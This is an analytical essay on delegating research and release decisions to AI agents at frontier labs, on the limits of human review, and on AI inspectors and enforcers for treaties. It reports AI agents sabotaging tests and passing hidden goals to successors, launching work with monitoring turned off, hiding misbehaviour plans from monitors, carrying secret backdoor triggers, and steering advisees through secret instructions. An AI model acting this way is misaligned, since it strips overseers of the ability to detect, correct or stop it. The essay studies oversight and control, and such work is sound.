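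Handing decisions to an AI system also gives some authority to the company that trained it. Park gave language models 20 decisions with two options each and tried to change their recommendations by changing the circumstances. After alignment training, Meta's Llama model was much less able to switch its recommendations, even when the circumstances gave a legitimate reason. Leading commercial models were at least about as rigid. Some of this rigidity is deliberate, because vendors also use alignment training to prevent harmful advice. But a business that relies on such a model cannot remove the rigidity by writing better instructions.

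### From research work to release decisions

AI companies are going through this process themselves. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a November report from the safety organization Apollo Research, describe how a company's research can pass to AI agents. They consider a handoff complete when agents develop their own successors and no person directs, reviews or authorizes the work. They divide it into three parts:

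| What passes to AI agents | Evidence from 2026 | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Research work, such as writing code and preparing training data | Claude wrote more than 90% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase. OpenAI's research organization used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each human workday. | Direct most of the work |
| Review of that work | AI monitors at Anthropic flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50. | Examine the cases that AI systems rank highest |
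| Decisions about research direction, training runs, safety and releases | In one Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment. | Set the overall direction and approve major steps |

Handing one part of the work to AI systems creates pressure to hand over the next. If a project takes 80 days of coding and experiments and 20 days of human review and decisions, halving the human time saves 10 percent of the total. Once agents do the coding and experiments ten times as fast, the project takes 28 days, and halving the human time saves more than a third. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. The company has also said that Claude's sessions spend about 80 percent of their time waiting for people. Managers therefore have an obvious reason to let agents approve more steps, although research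 would not necessarily go five times faster without those people, since one person can run many sessions at once.

The evidence that companies are handing work to AI systems is strong for research and review but much weaker for decisions. Apollo says in its report's summary that companies are increasingly handing off safety assessments and deployment decisions, but says in the detailed account that people still make the major decisions. Apollo also reports that companies expect to complete the handoff in 2027 or 2028. However, a company that expects its models to be able to run all its research by then has not necessarily decided to let them approve a release.

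### What it means that Claude "led" 26 percent

The best-known figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which the company published in September 2026. Claude "led" 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. The measure uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where it works without people. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* explains the upper levels:

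- At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction.
- At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises.
- At level 5, AI finds a problem, works out what to do, tests a solution and puts it into use with nobody involved.

More than 90 percent of the work was at level 3 or above. Anthropic found none at level 5, so people still supervised the work counted in the 26 percent. That figure is not Claude's share of the company's decisions, or of its progress, since a routine task and a major discovery can both be level 4.

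Anthropic compiled the measure from internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models to make the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges both the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method. Nobody can yet compare the figure with one from OpenAI or Google. An average can also hide the most important cases. A company where Claude led every task in a quarter of the research projects and none in the rest would have about the same total as one where Claude led a quarter of the tasks in each project, but only the first would have projects that ran almost without people. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to identify any line of research in which AI leads every task.

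Outside evaluators at METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that research done by AI probably caused most of the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed its early warning threshold.

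Anthropic removed much of the supporting evidence before publication. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that publishing the causes of the speedup could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He accepted that removing the evidence made METR's work harder to check. He also pointed to METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

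### How a bad handoff could continue itself

Apollo is most concerned about a "misalignment cycle", in which an agent with the wrong goals helps train its successor, passes those goals on, and sabotages the tests that would reveal them. The company then uses the successor, which is more capable but has the same hidden goals, to help develop the next model. This could happen without a sudden acceleration in research.

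Companies cannot rely on tests to rule out misalignment. Anthropic researchers deliberately trained a misaligned model called Hacker-Opus, and standard alignment tests failed to distinguish it from models in normal use. However, nobody has shown a full cycle happening in a company. The incidents of 2026 show that agents sometimes break rules and escape restrictions, which is only one step in the cycle.

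People review too few transcripts to catch many such agents. Anthropic's monitors flag 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand, so they must check 50 to 100 million in total. People read about 50 of that total, or at most one in a million. AI systems pick out the most worrying cases for them, but people would probably never see a case that the monitors misunderstood. Another monitor checks actions before they happen. Mint reports that this monitor examined more than a billion decisions in August and blocked one in 47,000. The low rate could mean that agents rarely misbehave or that the monitor misses some misbehavior.

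People may respond too slowly even to a correct warning. In September, an OpenAI agent reached an outside chatbot. A monitor flagged the behavior within 15 minutes and a person began looking at it three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to stop the run. A large incident could also produce more flags than reviewers can handle. At 50 transcripts a week, 5,000 flags would take almost two years to read, though a company would presumably assign more people in an emergency.

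### What Apollo asks governments to do

Pistillo and colleagues want a US government center, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to write a reporting standard quickly. Companies would report:

- how many deliberately planted flaws get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers
- how long people take to review and fix a problem after an agent causes it
- how much computing power agents can use for experiments without approval
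- which decisions only people may make, and any cases in which an agent made one anyway
- how often people reject bad proposals that testers have planted among the real ones

Independent assessors or officials would check the reports. The government could then prepare for a loss of control and know when to intervene. Two bills in Congress, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, would give officials emergency powers to intervene.

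Other fields often use planted flaws as a test. For example, the US Transportation Security Administration projects fake images of weapons onto airport X-ray screens to see whether its staff notice them. AI companies have started testing their automated monitors similarly, but none has published a comparable test of the people who act on the monitors' warnings.

These reports would not limit how many decisions a company hands to AI systems. A company could honestly report that agents choose all its experiments and continue to let them do so. The standard is more useful as preparation for limits, since officials could not enforce a rule about human decisions without knowing which decisions humans make now.

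### Why delegate at all?

The most obvious reason to hand decisions to AI systems is speed. An agent that can choose its next experiment does not have to wait until morning for someone to approve it. AI systems may also come to make better decisions than the people supervising them. If a system is right about 95 percent of yes-or-no questions and its supervisor about 80 percent, and their mistakes are unrelated, the system will be right in about 83 percent of their disagreements. The supervisor would then get better results by always accepting the system's answer.

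A third reason is safety. Kokotajlo, defending Plan A, argues that human researchers may be too few and too slow to solve alignment before someone builds superintelligence. Anthropic's figures give this some support. In one week in July, safety work received about 12 percent of the computing power for AI-driven research, compared with 6 percent for research as a whole. A company that kept its agents out of safety research but used them to make models more capable would probably increase the danger.

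The reply is that faster work leaves less chance to check it. This is more serious when a computer can't check the result, as with a claim that a new model has no hidden goals. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to Apollo, about 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours and produced text that would take one person at least 3,500 years to read. But a computer could check the proof, so people mainly had to confirm that it proved the right statement.

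People could check a sample of such claims. If agents produced 1,000 safety results a month, 2 percent of them were wrong, and experts checked 50 at random, the experts would have a 64 percent chance of finding at least one error, which might be enough to reveal a general problem. But if an agent sabotaged a single important result, they would have only a 5 percent chance of finding it. The argument for deferring to the more accurate system fails here too, because a misaligned agent could give excellent advice on every ordinary question and bad advice on the one that affects its successor.

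People also defer to AI systems when they should not. Apollo cites an Anthropic trial in which agents advising people on research decisions had secret instructions to favor a particular option. People chose that option 86 percent of the time. The importance of the result depends on how often they would have chosen it anyway, but it gives little reason to treat human approval as an independent check.

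### Why authority is hard to take back

A company can withdraw an AI agent's permissions in minutes, but its staff may then be unable to do the work. Anthropic has reported that its teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand. People who have not designed an experiment for two years will be slower at it, and new employees may never have learned how.

The company would also depend on the amount of work its AI systems do. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time. Its human staff could not replace them quickly, and some of the systems the staff would have to take over might be too complicated to run without AI.

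Competition makes this worse. If a company gave up the whole doubling of speed that METR estimated, it would make half as much progress as a rival that kept it, and a three-month lead would disappear in six months. Across METR's range of estimates, the lead would last between 4.5 and 13 months. A rule that applied to every company would remove this disadvantage, except against foreign companies that could ignore it.

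Finally, the systems might resist attempts to take back their authority. OpenAI has reported that some of its agents launched work with monitoring turned off. This shows that an agent with enough access can disable a tool people would need to take back its authority, though it doesn't show that these agents wanted to keep theirs.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the argument to whole societies. They think people could lose control even if no AI system tried to seize it. Economies, governments and cultures have served human needs partly because they depend on human workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AI does most of that work, a government that raises its money from data centers has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to their protests. Companies that have replaced their workers may use their wealth to influence the law, and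 the new laws may make further replacement easier. The result could be lock-in, which later people cannot undo even if they want to.

Critics answer that AI systems that really follow instructions would help people prevent this. Citizens could ask them to find harmful laws, explain the consequences and organize opposition. People would still own property and vote, and could tax AI companies to support everyone else. Skeptics add that the paper describes a possible path without showing how likely it is or how fast it would happen.

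Obedient AI systems might not be enough to keep people from losing their economic and political influence. A chief executive whose AI warns her about the long-term effects of replacing her staff may still replace them, because her competitors will replace theirs. The disagreement is largely about whether AI would help people coordinate before they lost that influence. Better alignment could prevent Apollo's misalignment cycle, which requires a system with the wrong goals, but gradual disempowerment could continue after alignment was solved. Preventing it would require laws that protect people's income and political power.

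### Keeping people in charge of weapons

Military commanders have less time to decide than research managers do. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles. Petrov had his own reason to doubt the system. An officer who had two minutes to respond to an AI system's recommendation, and no other source of information, would have formal authority but little basis for questioning the recommendation.

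President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement did not cover the systems that detect an attack or recommend a response, and it did not explain what human control required. The broader understanding between Trump and Xi that Bessent described two years later did not appear in any written statement. The two governments could therefore disagree about whether keeping people "involved" in military decisions means approving each strike, choosing targets in advance, or only being able to cancel an attack.

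A checkable pledge would need to name the decisions it covers and what a person must do before each one. Nuclear launch is the easiest case, because launch decisions are rare and both governments want to avoid an accidental war. They could promise never to connect a warning system directly to a launch system, and to require two people to confirm an incoming attack using information from separate sources. Officers from each country could watch the other's exercises. They would see only what the host chose to show them, but a government that could not demonstrate the procedure in an exercise probably would not follow it in a crisis.

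Drones and missile defenses are much harder to check. A software update can switch a drone between waiting for human approval and attacking without it, so inspectors who examined the drone would know little about how it operated later.

Records could help after a disputed attack. Each country would log who approved every strike and regularly send the other a short code calculated from the log, as in the data center scheme. In a dispute, the country could reveal the relevant entry, and the other could use the code to check whether anyone had changed it later. This check could not detect an entry that was false from the start, or establish whether the officer had really considered the strike. Timing would give a better clue about the officer's review, since someone who approved 200 targets in ten minutes spent an average of three seconds on each. A pledge could set a minimum review time for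 planned attacks, but not for defense against a missile that arrives in seconds.

### Limits on delegation

A company or government could reserve certain decisions for people. Apollo's examples include starting a large training run, releasing a model, weakening the monitoring of agents and shutting agents down. Anthropic has said it is considering mandatory human approval for some decisions, but it has not said which. Such a list is easy to write and publish, but it needs careful wording. If people had to approve every training run above a certain size, agents could avoid the requirement by splitting a large run into many smaller ones. A monthly limit on agents' total computing power would cover those smaller runs too.

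Planting fake proposals could show whether people really consider these decisions, but such tests work best when decisions are frequent. Airport staff see thousands of bags, so they can't easily anticipate a fake weapon. If a company approves 20 major training runs and releases a year, testers who wanted 20 trials a year would have to make half of all proposals fake. They could instead test the same officials in simulations, but people may be more careful there than usual. A company could also have a second team investigate each major decision without seeing the agents' recommendation. This would take more time, but it would restore some of the real authority that a signature alone does not provide.

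Under staged authority, agents would first make easily reversed decisions, then take on more important ones as they proved reliable. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) recommends stricter controls for irreversible actions, such as deleting a database, than for drafting an email. It also asks how many agents one person can oversee without becoming tired and missing errors. The paper would adjust supervision to the task, so a routine job might need only occasional checks.

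A good record supports only limited conclusions. If an agent makes 300 decisions without a serious error, a company can be about 95 percent confident that its rate of serious errors is below one in 100. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 decisions without a serious error, or more than eight years at ten a day. Companies replace their models every few months, and each new model would need a new record. A misaligned agent might also behave well until it received the authority it wanted. Staged authority is therefore best suited to frequent decisions with limited consequences, and it does not justify handing over rare decisions that could be catastrophic.

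A third option is to rehearse a return to human operation. Several times a year, a company would turn off its research agents without warning and have its staff test a model, repair a fault and restart a training run. Pilots similarly practice flying by hand. A one-day exercise every three months would take up about 1.6 percent of a year's working days. The company could time each task, find out which ones nobody could still do, and then retrain people or simplify the system. A one-day exercise would not prove that the staff could manage for a year, so an occasional longer one would be more informative.

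Rehearsals are the only one of these limits that directly tests whether people could take back control, and a rival or regulator could observe them more easily than judge whether a manager had thought about a proposal. They would also be useful under a pause agreement, because a government that wanted to stop automated research, as under the AI Futures Project's rule on which models may do such research, would already know whether its companies could continue essential work, such as security repairs, without the agents.

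## AI systems as monitors and enforcers of agreements

Some proposals for international agreements would use AI to make promises that a government could not easily take back. This is the opposite of what a company wants when it rehearses working without its AI agents, which is to be able to take authority back from them.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could assure its rivals that it would never use powerful AI to threaten their survival. This promise is hard to make credible because it must still hold after the United States has become much stronger and has far more to gain by breaking it. A sincere government may also lose power to an aggressive one, or change its mind once dominance is within reach. The gains could be so large that the risk to its reputation might not deter a government from breaking the promise. Patell and Guest therefore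 also consider "foreclosure guarantees", actions that would make the promise difficult or impossible for a government to break.

An AI system might be able to guarantee that a treaty will still be enforced as agreed years later, because the system that enforces it in ten years could be an exact copy of the one both countries tested at the start. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, suggests that rivals could agree on a compromise, design AI systems to pursue it, and give those systems enough military power to enforce it. The essay calls this idea speculative.

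### Inspector, agent or enforcer

AI systems could do three different jobs under an agreement:

- An inspector reads secret records and reports only whether they comply.
- A treaty-following agent works for one government but refuses orders that would breach the treaty.
- An enforcer acts against violators, for example by locking their chips.

An AI inspector has the least power, since people still decide how to respond to its reports. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a similar role for secure devices on chips, with the devices acting as a trusted third party between countries. An AI inspector could also investigate something odd that nobody had written a test for. But each country would need to know that the other had not trained the inspector to overlook certain violations.

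An AI system has the most power when it enforces an agreement. Davidson, for example, would let AI systems destroy data centers without human approval. Such an enforcer would punish even a nuclear power without hesitation, but it might also act on a false alarm.

### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

In *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, Maas and Olasunkanmi develop the idea of the treaty-following agent. It extends the idea of law-following AI, which refers to agents that obey their users but refuse to break the law. In *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) call law-following AI plausibly desirable.

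Suppose that a treaty forbids governments to use AI agents for automated AI research, and an official asks an agent to speed up the software that feeds data to a training run. In one possible design, the agent would reason in writing before it accepted the task:

1. It notices that the task might count as AI research and finds the relevant clause.
2. It considers what the clause could mean, and looks for earlier rulings if the text is unclear.
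3. It estimates how likely the task is to breach the treaty.
4. It compares that estimate with the legal risk the treaty allows.
5. It either does the work or refuses and suggests a legal alternative.

Drafters would need to define the allowed risk carefully. If the treaty allowed a 5 percent risk of breach for each task, an agent could accept 1,000 tasks with a 4 percent risk each, and about 40 would probably be breaches. A team of agents could also divide an illegal project so that every part looked legal on its own.

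A government might deploy an agent that can refuse its orders because a loyal agent that is willing to break the law would make the government's promises less believable. Such an agent might attack a rival's computers without an order because the attack would help its government. The rival could not tell whether an official had ordered the attack, so even an honest government would struggle to prove its good faith. The rival might then retaliate for an attack that nobody in that government had chosen.

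Lawless agents would also remove some obstacles to deliberate cheating. Officials who receive an illegal order may refuse it, leak it or worry about prosecution. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite experiments in which machine agents carried out requests to cheat much more often than people did.

Companies could face the same problem. Suppose two AI developers agree to adopt certain safety measures and share their profits, so that neither has to race. One company's agent could set up a business that pays the company's shareholders directly. The money would never pass through the company's accounts, so the other company might never find it or be able to claim it in court. If the other company expects this, it won't sign. Signing would be safer if the companies' agents carried out the agreement and a neutral inspector could confirm how they behaved.

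Treaty-following agents would help much less if a government could secretly run other agents without the restriction. The parties would have to specify whether their agreement covered agents in particular departments, the whole government or the whole country. Inspectors would then have to find any agents that broke the rule, which could mean searching for hidden data centers.

### Who decides what the treaty means

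The agents could apply the Vienna Convention's rules for interpreting treaties. These start with the ordinary meaning of the words, read in context and in light of the treaty's purpose, and take account of how the parties have since applied the treaty. If the meaning is still unclear, the agents can consult records of the negotiations.

Current models can do some of this work. In a 2025 international law competition for students, AI-written arguments received average to superior scores. Judges praised the organization of the arguments but found the legal analysis weaker. Maas and Olasunkanmi think today's agents are too unreliable for the job but expect later ones to be more suitable.

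Even good lawyers can disagree about what an agreement means, and a government would probably want its agents to choose the most favorable reading they could defend. Chinese agents might decide that writing faster data software was ordinary engineering, while American agents refused the same task because they considered it AI research. The parties would need some way to settle differences too large to ignore.

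The article suggests that the treaty could create a tribunal of human judges, whose rulings the agents would follow. The judges could also rule on hypothetical cases, so that the agents had precedents before a real dispute began. As a precaution, the treaty could require the agents to refuse a disputed task until the question was settled. That rule would protect the agreement, but it would also let a country obstruct its rival by disputing one task after another.

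A tribunal can fail too. The governments might leave the treaty if the tribunal's rulings strayed too far from what they had intended. A government could also disable the tribunal without leaving, as the United States did by blocking new appointments to the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body. In 2019, the body was left with too few members to hear appeals.

Someone might instead corrupt the sources the agents consult. Maas and Olasunkanmi describe a network of websites that published up to 10,000 pro-Russian articles a day, probably to influence language models. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims at least a third of the time. A government could similarly publish false evidence of how countries had interpreted a treaty. Agents that consulted only an authenticated archive would be harder to mislead.

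### Could AI systems commit more credibly than states?

*Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä's analysis for the Center on Long-Term Risk, examines how advanced AI systems might make credible promises to one another. It finds potentially serious drawbacks in every method.

One method is for each system to read the other's code. In the two-developer example, suppose A and B each hand the decision to a short program: "Pause if the other program is identical to this one. Otherwise, race." If both use it, both pause and get 3. If B secretly changes its program to race, the two programs no longer match, so A races too. B then gets 1 instead of the 4 it would get if A still paused, so it has no reason to cheat, even without a court or a penalty.

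However, modern AI systems are far more complex than a two-line program. Leskelä thinks they may be as hard to interpret as human brains, and that humans might even be better than AI systems at judging one another's honesty because humans share an evolutionary history. More advanced systems could eventually redesign themselves to be easier to understand. If so, credible promises would become possible only after a dangerous early period, when governments would need them most.

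The systems could instead build a much more capable arbitrator to judge whether their promises were sincere. If they built it together, none of them could easily bias it in secret. But the arbitrator might need to be vastly more intelligent than the systems it judged. Leskelä points out that scientists still cannot fully explain the nervous system of a worm with 302 neurons. The arbitrator would also have to keep growing as the other systems improved, and its cost might exceed the benefits of the agreements it made possible.

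A simple automatic device is easier to understand than an AI system. The Soviet Union is believed to have built a system that could launch a nuclear retaliation with very little human involvement. Such a device can make a destructive threat believable, but it cannot handle a complicated agreement or correct itself when something unexpected happens. Leskelä notes that weather and other unforeseen events have nearly caused mistaken nuclear launches.

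### What an inspection would have to prove

To rely on each other's treaty-following agents, governments would need to establish that the model they inspected is the one in use, and that it and later versions would obey the treaty even in untested situations. They would also need to establish that nothing outside the model, such as a second agent or a plan set in motion before the inspection, could undo the commitment.

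Inspectors might confirm that the running model is the approved one by comparing short codes calculated from each, if they could monitor the data center. Nobody can yet prove from a model's weights that it will always obey a treaty, and tests can miss a hidden trigger. Suppose a government trains an agent to ignore the treaty whenever it receives a secret 12-digit number. A million random tests would have only a one-in-a-million chance of finding that number, because there are a trillion possibilities.

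Inspectors could also read the agent's written reasoning, but that reasoning may not reflect how the agent reached its decision. In one experiment that Maas and Olasunkanmi cite, legal scholars asked models about unwritten international law. The models described the correct method for finding the answer but had used a different one. Other researchers penalized models for writing down plans to misbehave, and the models learned to hide the plans.

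One reply is that nobody can read a human judge's mind either, yet people trust judges who decide similar cases consistently. Governments could likewise trust AI agents that performed well in enough difficult cases. This is a good answer to concerns about ordinary legal mistakes, but it is much weaker against sabotage, because an agent with a secret trigger would behave consistently until someone used the trigger.

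### Rules for delegating authority

Legislatures already delegate decisions to experts they cannot fully supervise. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, looks for lessons in American administrative law, which controls how government agencies use their powers. He calls his analysis preliminary. His main lessons could apply to an AI enforcer as follows:

- **A limited mandate.** Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to guide its work, and must be explicit when it delegates a question of major importance. A treaty could let an enforcer lock chips that exceeded a training limit without letting it decide which other research was dangerous.
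- **True reasons.** An agency must explain why it acted and cannot invent a justification afterward. An enforcer would have to identify the records that led it to lock a data center.
- **Outside review.** Courts can check whether an agency considered all the evidence even when they lack the expertise to make the decision themselves. A human tribunal could do the same for an enforcer.
- **Public participation.** Agencies publish proposed rules and consider comments from the people affected. Companies and researchers could comment before an enforcer changed how it measured compute.

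The requirement to give true reasons is the hardest to transfer. Caputo hopes that tools for examining AI systems will eventually reveal more about their motives than people can learn about a human official's motives. At present, an AI enforcer could give a convincing explanation that had little to do with its decision, so reviewers would need to check the evidence themselves.

An enforcer should also not have the final say on the extent of its own powers. In 2024, the US Supreme Court ended judges' practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear law it administered. A treaty could likewise leave questions about an enforcer's authority to human judges.

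Congress can revoke its delegation to an agency by repealing the law that created the agency, though Caputo does not list this power. A treaty between rivals has no legislature above it, so the parties have to decide in advance who can revoke the enforcer's authority and whether one party can do it alone.

### The problem of the off switch

If a country can switch off an enforcer, it never has to accept a penalty larger than what it would lose by doing so. In the earlier example with two developers, racing against a rival that pauses yields 4 and mutual pausing yields 3. If the enforcer catches half of all breaches and imposes a penalty of 10, cheating yields 4 − 5 = −1 on average, so neither developer cheats. But a developer that can switch the enforcer off at a loss of 1 will do so whenever it is caught. The expected penalty then falls to 0.5 and cheating yields 3.5, which is more than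 the 3 from mutual pausing, so the pause fails.

The result changes if switching the enforcer off alerts the rival in time to resume the race. A cheater that is caught then gets 1 from the race instead of 4, and still loses 1 for switching the enforcer off. Cheating now yields 2 on average, so the pause holds. An enforcer with an off switch can therefore still be useful as an alarm, but the agreement depends on the rival's response, as it would without an enforcer.

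Treaty-following agents have this weakness by design. Maas and Olasunkanmi say that a government should be able to stop its agents at a moment's notice. They cite that control as one reason to hold the government legally responsible for what the agents do.

Removing the off switch creates the opposite danger, lock-in, which a Forethought essay defines as an event after which far fewer long-term futures remain likely. The essay argues that once AI can do everything people can, an institution run by AI systems could pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years. Most of the world's economic and military powers would have to agree to create the institution and let it defend itself. The essay assumes that researchers can solve alignment, and it argues only that such an institution is feasible, not that it is likely.

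An institution that uses AI to enforce a treaty could store copies of its goals in many places and restore an original version of the AI system whenever a new kind of question arose. It could also have several copies vote on each case. If five copies each had an independent 10 percent chance of misjudging a case, the majority would be wrong less than 1 percent of the time. But voting wouldn't correct errors that all the copies share, such as enforcing a wrong number written into the treaty.

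The essay also describes a less extreme design, in which an institution resists every source of change except a few that its founders approve, such as a democratic vote. An enforcer could similarly ignore orders from any single government but follow an agreed procedure for changing the treaty.

### A compute limit that proves wrong

Suppose the United States and China believe a dangerous model would take at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train. They ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and let an AI enforcer lock the chips of anyone who exceeds the limit. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, their tenfold safety margin disappears in about two years. After five years, a dangerous model takes about 4 × 10²² FLOP, but the enforcer still permits runs up to about 24 times that size because they are within the limit.

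The limit could also be too low. Research might show that models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP are safe, while the enforcer keeps locking the chips of hospitals that want to train better diagnostic systems. The treaty could provide three ways to correct either mistake:

| Remedy | If the limit is too high | If the limit is too low |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry after five years | Dangerous runs stay legal for almost three years, and then every limit ends unless both countries renew | Hospitals wait until the treaty expires |
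| Joint override | Both countries can lower the limit at once, but either can refuse | Both can raise it at once, but either can refuse |
| Human review | A panel can lower the limit when it sees the danger | A panel can raise the limit or allow exceptions |

Shorter terms would let countries correct mistakes sooner but give the treaty more chances to collapse. If each renewal had a 90 percent chance of success, a treaty with five-year terms would need one renewal to last ten years and would have a 90 percent chance of doing so. With two-year terms it would need four renewals, and the chance would fall to 66 percent. The countries could reduce this risk by letting only the enforcer's power to lock chips expire. The training limit would remain law, and governments would have to enforce it themselves until they renewed the enforcer's mandate.

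A joint override binds each country most firmly, because neither can free itself alone. But requiring both to agree would also let a country that was about to benefit from dangerous runs block a lower limit. The treaty could instead let either country lower the limit for 30 days but require both to raise it, much as MIRI's draft lets the head of its technical body tighten the rules temporarily. A country that had fallen behind might abuse this power to delay its rival, so the treaty would also have to restrict how often each country could use it.

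Human review is the most flexible remedy, but it is slow. A violator with 10,000 chips could finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in three days, long before a panel that needed two weeks could approve a shutdown. The enforcer would have to lock the chips first and let the panel review the decision afterward. That is acceptable if the panel can unlock the chips, but not if the enforcer has destroyed them. The panel would also need its own experts, because an AI system that supplied all the evidence could largely determine the outcome.

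These remedies can be combined. People could review the limit every six months, with a joint override for emergencies. The enforcer's powers could also expire on a set date, in case the review and the override both failed. The countries would still be exposed if they disagreed about the danger, because no procedure can both let one country act alone and prevent it from doing so.

The override would also have to work if the enforcer were faulty. A misaligned system could ignore an instruction, so the two governments would need a physical way to disconnect the enforcer, which they would have to test regularly. An hour-long test would give violators little opportunity, since even 100,000 chips need about seven hours to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.
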